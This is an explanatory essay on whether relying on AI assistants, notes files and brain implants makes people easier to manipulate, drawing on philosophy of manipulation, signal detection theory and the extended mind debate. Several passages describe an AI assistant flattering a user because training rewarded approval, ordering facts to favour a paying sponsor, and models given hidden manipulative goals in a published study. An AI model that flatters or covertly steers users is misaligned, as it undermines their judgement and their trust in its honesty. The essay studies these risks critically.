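# Cognitive integration with AI tools and human susceptibility to manipulation

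## What the question is and why it is asked

People have long used lists, diaries and calculators to help them think. They now also store memories in devices, take answers and opinions from AI assistants and, in a few cases, connect their brains to computers. Cognitive integration is the degree to which a person has made such a tool part of how she remembers, reasons or decides, through constant access, habit and trust. The question is whether integration makes it easier for someone else to influence a person's beliefs and goals.

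Suppose a stroke has left a retired teacher unable to speak or use her hands. An implant records her brain activity, and software turns it into words on a screen. She uses the implant to keep a notes file of phone numbers, what her doctor told her, and what she has decided about her care. She also consults an AI assistant all day about things like her medicines, the news, and a letter to her landlord. Who could change what she believes or wants by changing one of these tools?

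The notes file is the simple case. Anyone who can open it can edit it, including a relative, a carer, an intruder with her password, or an employee of the company that stores it. If one of them changes "decided against the operation" to "decided for the operation", she may later read the line as her own earlier decision. The editor can do this without arguing with her, given only access to the file and some idea of what she would find believable.

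More people can influence the assistant. The company behind it can change its behaviour for every user at once. People who write web pages that the assistant looks up can get their claims into its answers, and someone with access to her account may be able to alter what it has stored about her. An assistant also writes new text to fit each question, so someone could mislead her without finding and falsifying an existing entry.

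An implant that only records her brain activity cannot put a belief into her head. But whoever controls its software could change the words it produces, so that her family reads an answer she never intended, and could learn things about her from the recordings. If the implant also stimulates her brain, whoever controls it has a more direct way to influence her, without sentences that she could read and doubt. It is much harder to establish how far stimulation could affect her beliefs and goals.

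### The tools and the terms

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. It is called "large" because it contains billions of adjustable values or more. Developers then train the model further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, written for a group of more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that improvements in AI increasingly come from this later stage.

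An assistant, or chatbot, is the product that a company builds around such a model. It usually includes written instructions from the company, which the user does not normally see, and often a search tool and a memory of earlier conversations. All of these can affect an answer. Some assistants link to the web pages they used, but claims from those pages and claims from the model's training can appear together in the same style.

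Newer assistants also act on a user's behalf. OpenAI's Dots, which opened to $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026, can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they learn what matters to a user and "find ways to help before you ask". In one of the company's examples, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, looks up the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The user can reject a proposal like this one, but she can't check options that the dot doesn't show her.

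Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce mental work, such as writing a shopping list. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, give the examples of saving passwords on a computer and, with no device involved, tilting one's head to read a sideways page. Someone who does not have to remember passwords can use a long, different one for each account, which is safer than reusing a memorable one. A shopper with a list forgets less and has attention to spare. Guingrich and colleagues also note a risk that with habitual use, the ability to do the task may weaken until the person cannot manage without the tool. This harm is separate from manipulation, because a person can become dependent on a tool that does not mislead them.

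Reliance is believing or acting on a tool's output. Most reliance is sensible, such as trusting a calculator. Overreliance is relying on wrong output when the person could have caught the mistake. People who offload a task can rely on the result to different degrees. A lawyer who has an AI assistant draft a contract may read every clause before signing it, or may sign it without reading it.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects the brain to a computer to record brain activity, stimulate the brain, or both. Some BCIs use electrodes in a cap on the scalp. Others, like the teacher's, require surgery. Few people have an implant that decodes speech or movement.

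Assistants, by contrast, are widely used. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion active users, according to Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, as reported in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which studied messages from accounts that individuals mostly manage themselves, found that the leading uses are practical guidance, writing and searching for information. People more often have ChatGPT produce something at work, while outside work the largest category is "asking", the kind of use most directly relevant to belief.

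*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. About half never use chatbots, about a quarter use them several times a week or less, and another quarter use them daily, including 4% who use them almost constantly. Roughly four in ten adults look up information with chatbots, 13% get news from them and one in ten turn to them for emotional support. Six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so some people read AI-written answers without ever using a chatbot.

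These figures measure use, which is only one part of integration. Trust is another, and it can't be inferred from the number of hours a person spends with the tool. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), yet Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society and to harm them personally. People who are pessimistic about AI in general could still believe whatever the assistant says about a rash or a tax form.

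### The argument in four steps

The case for thinking that integration exposes people to manipulation runs as follows.

1. The more integrated a tool is, the less its user checks its output.
2. A user who checks less accepts more of the content that someone has planted in the tool.
3. Someone is able to plant content in the tool.
4. What the user accepts lasts, and it changes her beliefs or goals.

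If all four steps hold, integration makes a person more susceptible, meaning more likely to accept planted or misleading content than she or similar people would be in another condition. It would then also open her to manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits her judgement instead of giving her honest reasons to weigh. Each step is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

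It is somewhat plausible that people habitually check an integrated tool less, because checking every output would use up the effort that offloading was meant to save. A tool that has been right a thousand times also gives people some reason to trust it, but that trust becomes a risk if somebody later alters the tool. Experience can also make people check more. A daily user has more chances than a beginner to find out where the assistant fails, and someone who has missed two trains because the assistant invented departure times will probably check the next one.

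How much more planted content a user accepts when she checks less depends on how good the checks are. Let *c* be the chance that she checks an item and *d* the chance that a check exposes a planted one. If she accepts everything she has not exposed, she accepts a planted item with probability 1 − *cd*. Suppose, for illustration, that a light user of AI checks four answers in ten, a heavy user checks one in ten, and a check exposes half of the planted items. The light user then accepts 80% of them and the heavy user 95%. If the forgeries improve so that a check exposes only one in twenty, the shares become 98% and 99.5%, and the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 1.5. When planted content is this hard to spot, integration adds little to the risk, because people who check more often also accept nearly all of it.

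Who can plant anything differs from tool to tool. For a private notes file it may be a handful of people, whereas a change to a popular assistant reaches everyone who uses it. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most people who use language models use one of a very few, and argue that updates to how these models handle belief-laden subjects could shift many users' beliefs in the same direction. This is an argument about a possible effect, not a measured one. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that less than 200 days after ChatGPT began to carry advertising, the advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers. It describes the service to them under the heading "Where decisions take shape". The revenue shows that outsiders will pay to reach people while they are making up their minds, but it is no evidence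 that advertisers can buy a change to an answer as well as a place beside it.

Guingrich and colleagues distinguish one-off deference to an AI from a belief that goes on guiding a person's reasoning and actions at other times and in other contexts. A person can act on a false answer about a bus and forget it by evening, but the argument depends on beliefs that last. It takes even more to change a person's goals. If an assistant steers the teacher to a more expensive brand of tea, she spends more money, but what she wants out of life presumably stays the same.

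This kind of argument can hold for one tool and fail for another. An edited notes file may satisfy every step without any advanced technology. An implant that only records could be easy for intruders to access and still leave its owner's beliefs unchanged, because it gives her no information to accept.

### Why persuasion is not enough

Much of the public worry about AI and manipulation rests on evidence that AI can influence people. Bengio and colleagues, summarizing research on influence and manipulation, report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. This finding is serious, but such experiments don't test whether relying on AI makes people easier to manipulate. They compare the effect of one text with that of another, or of no text. Good human writing would also have influenced the people who read the AI's text, and they may never have depended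 on an AI for anything.

To test the four-step argument, a researcher has to vary dependence as well as content. The simplest design divides both more dependent and less dependent users into those who see planted content and those who see clean content, making four groups. Suppose planted content raises belief in a false claim by ten percentage points among less dependent users. If it also raises belief by ten points among more dependent users, the AI has misled people but dependence has made no difference. A rise of 25 points among more dependent users would be evidence for the argument.

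Comparing existing heavy and light users of AI tools can't reliably show whether dependence makes people easier to manipulate. The two groups differ in age, as the Pew figures show, and very likely in much else, so any difference in their beliefs may have existed before either group used a chatbot. Heavy users also see more answers. If one answer in a thousand contains a planted falsehood, a person who asks twenty questions a day will see about seven such answers a year, while a person who asks one a day will see one roughly every three years. The first person may well end up with more false beliefs even if both are equally easy to fool. That extra exposure is a reason to worry about heavy use, but it doesn't show whether dependence makes people less wary.

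Three literatures bear on the argument, and each addresses only part of it. Philosophers of the extended mind ask whether things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind; their standard example is Otto, an imagined man with memory loss who depends on a notebook. They can work out what makes a tool part of someone's thinking, and whether the person must accept its output without checking. If so, any tool that becomes part of a person's mind also becomes a way to manipulate that person. This analysis cannot show how often people actually check a tool's output.

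Answering that question requires psychology. Researchers who study offloading and automation can alter a list that a participant has saved, or give her wrong advice labelled as coming from a computer, and count how often she accepts it. They can also randomly assign people to use a tool or work without it, which avoids the problem that heavy users already differed from other people. These experiments bear most directly on whether people check what a tool gives them and whether they accept it. They are less informative about whether a planted belief lasts as long as a week, because a typical session is short and the stakes are low.

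Research on BCI security comes from engineers and computer scientists, who study what an attacker with access to a device could read from it or make it do. They can establish that an attacker can tamper with a given interface, and how much skill and access the attack requires. An attack that sends a cursor the wrong way shows that a signal can be tampered with, but not whether any kind of tampering could alter what the owner believes or wants. Answering that requires evidence about people as well as devices.

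## What manipulation is and how susceptibility to it can be measured

Philosophers agree more easily on examples of manipulation than on a definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) uses the running example of Irving, who wants Tonya to drop her plans and follow his. He might exaggerate the advantages of his idea, nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his advice. These tactics are neither coercion, which would force her to comply, nor rational persuasion, which would give her honest reasons that she could weigh and reject.

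The answer affects which uses of an AI assistant count as manipulative. Suppose the retired teacher asks her assistant to compare two home-care agencies, one of which pays the company that runs the assistant. Everything it says is true, but it puts the paying agency's strengths first and spends a whole paragraph on the rival's one bad inspection. Another day she shows it a muddled letter to her landlord, and it calls the letter superb. Nobody at the company wanted flattery, but the training process rewarded answers that users liked, and users liked praise. Later the assistant advises her to take one of her medicines in the evening and gives a sound argument with good evidence, but she follows the advice after reading only the first line.

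The first two cases are realistic. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI conversations and that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users.

### Rival accounts of manipulation

One long-standing idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message changes behaviour without any thought. It doesn't cover Irving's tactics or any of the assistant's answers, because Tonya and the teacher still think about what to do. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, including the flattery but also a graphic smoking warning and a job applicant's good suit. Moti Gorin's version falls in between. On his account, a manipulator deliberately uses a kind of influence that fails to track reasons. The sponsored comparison fits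 this well, since the order of the facts depends on a payment rather than the teacher's needs.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state. Robert Noggle's 1996 version covers beliefs, desires, emotions and attention. Attention is faulty when a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice, which explains how someone can manipulate a person with true facts. The teacher has no false belief about either agency, but she exaggerates how much one inspection matters. Her pride in the letter is faulty too, but Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to produce such a state, and nobody tried to produce this one. Nagging and peer pressure are also hard for the account to explain, because people can see their situation accurately and still give in.

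Treating manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion makes nagging and peer pressure easier to explain. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He isn't convinced and he could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. None of the assistant's three answers pressures the teacher this way, though an assistant that acted hurt when she ignored its advice would. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among several, so an answer without pressure may still be manipulative.

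Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online technology, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. By this definition, the sponsored comparison is manipulation if the company conceals the payment. A "sponsored" label makes the case less clear, because the teacher could know about the payment and still not notice how the order of the facts influences her.

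Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some manipulation happens in plain view. In one example, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk adds that if manipulation must stay hidden, a trick that the target sees through was never manipulation, even though the person who played it did exactly the same thing. He proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons they may have to do so. On this account, the sponsored comparison is manipulation, with or without a label, if the company chose the order of the facts without caring whether it helped her see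 which agency suited her.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

The flattering assistant is a difficult case for any account of manipulation that requires a deliberate manipulator. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that someone must intend the influence to be hidden. Other philosophers require less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want another person to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman whose extravagant presents make her neglectful relatives feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend this.

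An AI system may not have intentions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) therefore treats incentive and intent as separate questions, alongside covertness and harm. A system has an incentive, in this sense, to do whatever increases its reward. The flattering assistant had an incentive to flatter even though nobody intended it. One could also fault the developer, since a company that trains its model on users' approval and never checks whether the model's praise is deserved is careless in roughly Klenk's sense.

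Intention matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but much less for measuring how easily people are influenced. Undeserved praise has the same effect on the teacher's view of her letter whether or not anyone planned it.

In the *International AI Safety Report* 2026, Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influence that pursues a goal by altering what a person believes or does "without their full awareness or understanding", which is close to the hidden-influence account. Concealed sponsorship fits this definition, and so does the flattery if a training objective counts as a goal. The report does discuss unintended manipulative effects. An open guilt trip may not qualify. If "full" is read strictly, a lot of ordinary medicine and teaching would also count as manipulation, because patients and pupils seldom understand everything that persuades them.

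The advice about the medicine is not manipulation on most of these accounts, since the assistant gave honest reasons and hid nothing. But it isn't quite rational persuasion either. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, and the teacher didn't scrutinise it. She would have followed the advice even if the argument had been nonsense, so anyone who gained control of the assistant could easily manipulate her. Her susceptibility depends on what she would accept, so researchers have to measure it separately from what the assistant does.

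### Sensitivity and criterion

The simplest measure of susceptibility is the share of planted claims that a person accepts. But someone who believes nearly everything and someone who can't tell convincing false claims from true ones may get similar scores. Signal detection theory separates these two weaknesses. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, applies it to news. The paper distinguishes between people's ability to tell real stories from fake ones and their general tendency to call stories real or fake.

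Suppose a researcher shows someone a mixture of genuine and planted claims. Let *H* be the share of genuine claims she accepts and *F* the share of planted ones. Her sensitivity, *d′*, and her criterion, *c*, are:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that each claim gives her some impression of how true it is. The impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for genuine claims and one for planted claims, and she accepts every claim above a cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. It is zero if she accepts planted claims as often as genuine ones. The criterion is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive value means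 that she is strict and a negative value that she is lenient. (This *c* has no connection with the chance of checking an item.)

Person A accepts 80% of genuine claims and 40% of planted ones. Since z(80%) is 0.842 and z(40%) is −0.253, A's sensitivity is 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10. The table compares A with two other people.

| Person | Genuine accepted (*H*) | Planted accepted (*F*) | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
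|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| B | 98% | 83% | 1.10 | −1.50 |
| C | 98% | 95% | 0.41 | −1.85 |

B accepts more than twice as many planted claims as A only because she is more lenient. She is just as good at telling them from genuine ones. If she were as strict as A, she would accept 40% of planted claims instead of 83%, but she would also reject 20% of genuine claims instead of 2%. C is somewhat more lenient than B, but her larger problem is that planted and genuine claims look much the same to her. If she were as strict as A, she would still accept 54% of planted claims, and only 69% of genuine ones. To accept only 40% of planted claims, she would have to reject 44% of genuine ones.

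A warning to be more sceptical could therefore help B, but it would mostly make C reject true claims. C needs help telling planted claims from genuine ones, such as a record of who last edited a file, or practice at spotting forgeries. There is some evidence that practice can work. The LessWrong essay *reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 people, which found that games and videos about misinformation improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical in general.

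B's leniency may be sensible with an assistant that is nearly always honest. If one claim in a thousand is planted, adopting A's stricter criterion would make her reject about 420 more genuine claims for each additional planted claim she rejected. Her leniency becomes harmful if someone tampers with the assistant and she has no reason to notice.

A person who seldom checks can get the same scores as C without having poor judgement. The heavy AI user in the earlier example, who checks one item in ten, accepts 95% of planted claims. If she also accepts 98% of genuine ones, her scores match C's. She may be good at spotting planted claims when she checks. A researcher would have to get her to check every item to find out whether she has lost that ability or just isn't using it.

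In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) add a third factor, myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's existing views. This matters for assistants that know their users, because someone who controlled such an assistant could pick falsehoods that fit a user's views. The user might accept them even if they are strict about other claims.

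### Testing whether dependence makes people easier to manipulate

The four-group design described earlier varies dependence and planted content separately. A researcher might vary dependence by randomly assigning people to work with or without an assistant for a month. She would show everyone the same number of items, so that dependent users don't see more planted ones. The main result is the interaction, which is the effect of planted content on dependent users minus its effect on the others. With the earlier figures of 25 and ten percentage points, the interaction is 15 points. If the planted content is mixed with genuine content, she can also calculate *d′* and *c* to see whether dependence has made people worse at telling the two apart or only more lenient.

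Detecting an interaction as large as planted content's average effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. This is because, with four groups of equal size, the interaction estimate has twice the standard error. The interaction can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose planted content raises acceptance from 10% to 20% among less dependent users and from 40% to 55% among dependent users. The effect is larger for dependent users in percentage points (15 against 10) but slightly smaller in z units (0.38 against 0.44), so the researcher should choose the scale before she sees the data.

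Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied manipulation but not dependence in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was not instructed to use those tactics and was told not to deceive. A control group read information cards instead. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so counting manipulative sentences cannot replace measuring their effects. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI only after the conversation, which could have changed their answers, so it is hard to tell from the data whether people who already trusted AI were easier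 to manipulate.

Most other persuasion experiments also vary what the AI writes, but not how much the reader depends on it. Experiments in which researchers insert words into participants' saved lists come closer to the right design, but they test memory rather than opinions.

Surveys are cheaper, but a general tendency to trust could explain their results. Suppose half of a population is trusting and half is wary. Trusting people accept 60% of planted claims and wary people accept 30%, and using AI has no effect on either group. If 70% of the trusting people but only 30% of the wary ones are heavy users, then heavy users accept 51% of planted claims and light users 39%. A survey would show a 12-point gap that using AI did not cause. The researcher could measure trust and adjust for it, but if using AI also makes people more trusting, the adjustment would remove part of the effect she wants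 to measure.

Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find its content persuasive. Long conversations may make people easier to persuade, or people who find an assistant persuasive may keep talking to it. They also report that people who use AI frequently are just as likely to be deceived by it as others are. This doesn't support the idea that experience protects people or that frequent use makes them more vulnerable, though both effects could exist and cancel out.

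In *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026) measure sensitivity and criterion separately in a survey about news consumption and Russia's war against Ukraine. Measuring the two separately in a survey can show which one differs between groups of news consumers, but it can't establish that their news habits caused the difference.

### The case against gullibility

Some psychologists think people are harder to fool than worries about manipulation suggest. *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Dan Sperber and colleagues, argues that humans evolved ways of filtering what others tell them. People gain a great deal from listening to others but could also lose a great deal if misled, so without any defences they would do better to stop listening. People consider whether a source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits with what they already believe. Much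 of this happens quickly, without a deliberate decision to check.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, takes the argument further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information, and that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to persuade anyone who wasn't already inclined to agree. He also argues that people who are too tired or distracted to think carefully fall back on their existing beliefs, which makes them more stubborn. If he is right, a user who puts little thought into an assistant's answers will not necessarily accept more of them.

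Research on persuasion gives this view some support. According to *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, it is difficult to change people's minds reliably over short periods. Getting someone to agree to a small favour before asking for a large one explains only about 2–3% of the variation in whether people comply. Opening with an outrageous request and then asking for something smaller gets more people to say yes, but one meta-analysis found no statistically significant effect on what they then did. Bengio and colleagues add that mistakes have more serious consequences in real life than in a laboratory, and that competing viewpoints may limit the influence of any single source. Competing viewpoints may offer less protection to someone who gets most of her information through one assistant.

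Other findings are harder to reconcile with strong vigilance. The LessWrong essay also reports that repeating a false statement makes people rate it as more true, even when they know the correct answer, and that a weaker effect remains after a month. The effect is smaller for very implausible statements and strongly held political beliefs. An assistant that someone consults every day has many chances to repeat a false statement. The essay calls for more research on long-term influence and dependency, which short experiments do not capture.

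If people are as vigilant as Sperber and Mercier argue, the interaction should be small when a planted claim conflicts with something the user knows or cares about, however integrated the tool is. People should also trust a tool less after catching it in a mistake. Dependence should matter more when a claim concerns something unfamiliar and comes from a tool with a long record of being right. An edited notes file may be even harder to guard against. If the teacher reads "decided for the operation" in her own file, she has little reason to ask whether the note is honest, because she thinks she wrote it.

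## When a tool counts as part of a person's thinking

The teacher uses her notes file much as other people use their memories. Some philosophers hold that a file like hers can literally be part of its owner's mind. If they are right, someone who edits the file interferes with her mind without touching her brain. The best-known argument for this view, the extended mind thesis, is in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998).

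Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and goes to 53rd Street too.

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. People have countless beliefs that they aren't thinking about.
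2. Stored information counts as a belief because of what it does: it is there when the person needs it, and it guides her reasoning and actions.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook does the same for Otto.
4. The entry's being outside his skin is not, by itself, a reason to treat it differently.
5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and part of his mind is in the notebook.

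Under a rule of thumb called the parity principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head. The rule covers processes as well as stored facts. In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a brain implant turned the shape, we would call that thinking, so we should say the same of using the button.

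A common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address by reading it. Clark answers in *Memento's Revenge* that one could just as well say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. In practice, both use the information without thinking about where it is.

Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

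- **Constant use:** he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he reads without checking it.
- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Philosophers call these conditions "trust and glue". Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether to require past endorsement, because people may pick up ordinary beliefs without consciously accepting them. Clark drops this condition from his later list and requires only that endorsement be "more-or-less" automatic, with about as much trust as people give to a clear memory, so Otto may question an odd entry now and then.

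### The case for keeping the mind in the head

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends a more cautious view, embedded cognition, in which thinking depends heavily on things outside the body, often in surprising ways. Someone looking for a friend in an otherwise empty room doesn't need a detailed picture of the room in her head, because she can look for whatever is moving. On this view, the room helps her think but isn't part of her mind. Since embedded cognition explains the same behaviour and requires fewer changes to our existing ideas, Rupert argues that we should prefer it unless the extended view explains something more.

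He also presents a dilemma about requiring past endorsement. Suppose Otto can always ring directory enquiries, does so whenever he needs a number, and believes what the operator tells him. Without the requirement, he would already have a belief about what every listed person's number is, which is absurd. Keeping the requirement avoids this result, but conscious endorsement happens inside the head, so the head becomes special again and the notebook starts to look like a tool that Otto's mind uses.

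The first half of the dilemma seems to me​ the stronger.

Ordinary long-term memory is part of the mind even though it makes no decisions, so needing the brain's approval doesn't obviously disqualify another store of information. Clark makes this point against another critic, Keith Butler, who thinks the real mind is whatever makes the final decisions. Clark replies that if only the frontal lobes made them, Butler would have to say that nothing else in the brain was part of the mind.

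Rupert also argues that notebooks and memories work too differently for one science to cover both. People keep track of a conversation in their heads, and trying to do so by writing and flipping through pages would ruin it. Clark accepts that they differ. Memories, for example, shift and merge over time, while notebook entries stay as they are. But he thinks what matters is how the information guides Otto once he has retrieved it. The dispute is therefore largely about step 3, and about how closely two things must resemble each other to count as doing the same job.

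In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that being connected to a mind does not make something part of it. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and give the answer they attribute to Clark: "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Nerve cells drive muscles without being part of them, and a notebook can likewise be connected to Otto without being part of his mind. They say we need to know what makes a process cognitive before we can decide what belongs to a mind. They propose that cognition must involve states that have meaning in their own right, whereas ink marks mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean.

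Clark replies that people can think by imagining overlapping circles that stand for sets, where the overlap gets its meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention explains the meaning of circles on paper, but that the mental image may get its meaning in another way. Even if they are right, Clark can say that Otto's notebook belongs to a larger system that includes his brain, whose states do have their own meaning. The pencil example shows that being connected to a person isn't enough to make an object part of their thinking, but it is less damaging to the argument about Otto, which also relies on the notebook entry's function.

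### Integration as a matter of degree

Researchers can study how closely a person and a tool work together without deciding where the mind ends. Richard Menary takes this approach to integration, asking how people manipulate external symbols and how learning to do so changes a person. For example, a child who learns multiplication on paper can later do it in her head. On this approach, a notebook doesn't have to resemble memory. It is useful partly because it keeps text unchanged, which brains do badly.

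Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, builds on this work and describes integration along several dimensions, each a matter of degree. Most mean roughly what their names suggest. Transparency is how easily a person can use the tool and understand what it presents. Individualisation is how closely the tool fits one particular user, and transformation is how much using it changes the user's brain and skills, or the tool itself. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements, for a committed user of each tool.

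| Dimension | Otto's notebook | Search engine | AI assistant with memory | BCI that decodes speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Two-way: he writes, then reads | Mostly one-way, from other people's pages | Reciprocal: each reply shapes the next request | Mostly from brain to screen |
| Accessibility | High | High | High | Medium: needs working equipment |
| Durability | High | High | Medium to high | High while the implant works |
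| Trust | High | Medium | Varies widely | Medium: she can see its errors |
| Transparency | High | High | High | Low at first, then higher |
| Individualisation | High | Low to medium | High, partly automatic | High |
| Transformation | High | Medium | Uncertain | High |

The teacher's implant scores well on most rows, but it stores none of her beliefs and works more like a voice than a memory. A high level of integration therefore isn't enough to determine what a tool contributes to someone's thinking or what an intruder could do with it.

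The assistant's high score for transparency can also mislead, because transparency here means that the assistant is easy to use and its answers are easy to read. The user may still not know where an answer came from. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink point out in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* that many user-friendly systems reveal little about how they work or what biases they contain.

Heersmink declines to rank the dimensions, but trust is the most directly relevant to manipulation because it affects whether the user checks the information. He describes an Australian television commercial in which a parent shops from a list on a smartphone while a child at home adds treats to it from the family computer. People trust their own lists partly because they assume nobody else has changed them.

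### Whether an AI assistant can qualify

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail their conditions for most people, except those unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Clark later judged that mobile access to Google would fail too, because people don't automatically endorse what they find. Smartphones have made constant use and easy access ordinary, but automatic endorsement depends on the user. An AI assistant may therefore count as part of the mind of someone who believes whatever it tells her, but not of someone who compares its answers with other sources.

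Past endorsement is harder to satisfy. If the teacher tells her assistant that she is allergic to penicillin and it stores this, the entry is like a line in Otto's notebook. It is there because she accepted the fact. But the assistant may also store its own summary of a conversation, such as "prefers to avoid surgery", which she has never seen. And if she asks whether she can take two of her medicines together, it composes a new answer, which she can't have endorsed in the past.

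Without the requirement of past endorsement, the teacher would already believe everything the assistant would tell her on any subject, which repeats Rupert's telephone example on a much larger scale. Unlike Otto's notebook, which contains "53rd Street" whether or not he opens it, the assistant often has no fixed answer for her to have believed. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) explains that an algorithm picks each word of the reply from among the likelier candidates, so the same question can produce different answers.

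An assistant that holds none of a person's beliefs could still be part of her reasoning, as the Tetris button is supposed to be. Clowes and colleagues describe Anna, an architect who works out her designs with drawing software. They credit her with the designs, partly because she controls how information moves between her and the software. A person who asks an assistant one question and accepts the reply has much less control over that exchange.

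Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that generative AI needs its own category. Unlike a notebook, it adds something new to what its user wrote, but they don't regard it as a genuine agent, as a colleague is. They use the term "midtended cognition" for when a system's contributions become part of something a person is intentionally making, while she keeps some sense of being its author. In their example, someone describing the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing can't find the right word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it as what he meant. Software that completes sentences can do the same.

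Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare such cases along two dimensions, depth and width. Depth is how finely the contributions of person and machine are interwoven, from whole texts through sentences, words and letters to bodily movement and, at the deepest level, brain activity. Width is how much context the system draws on, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read. Most exchanges with a chatbot are shallow enough to count as conversation, because each side produces complete messages. If the teacher's speech software began to suggest the ends of her sentences, it would be working at the depth they have in mind.

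At that depth, people may find it hard to tell which ideas were theirs. A person may adopt a suggestion because she was about to say the same thing, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that her own words would be worse. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who hesitates over the wine list until his smart glasses suggest a wine. It suits his taste and his meal, and he might have chosen it himself, but he might also have chosen either of two others on the list. The suggested wine's producer has paid for the promotion. The example shows how someone could mistake a planted preference for his own, but not how often this happens.

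### What depends on where the mind ends

If an intruder changes Otto's entry to "43rd Street" while he is asleep, Otto will go to the wrong street the next day. The extended and embedded views both predict this, and both can explain that it happens because the intruder could reach the notebook, the forgery was believable, and Otto didn't check. The four-step argument about integration and manipulation concerns causes like these, so researchers can test it without settling where the mind ends.

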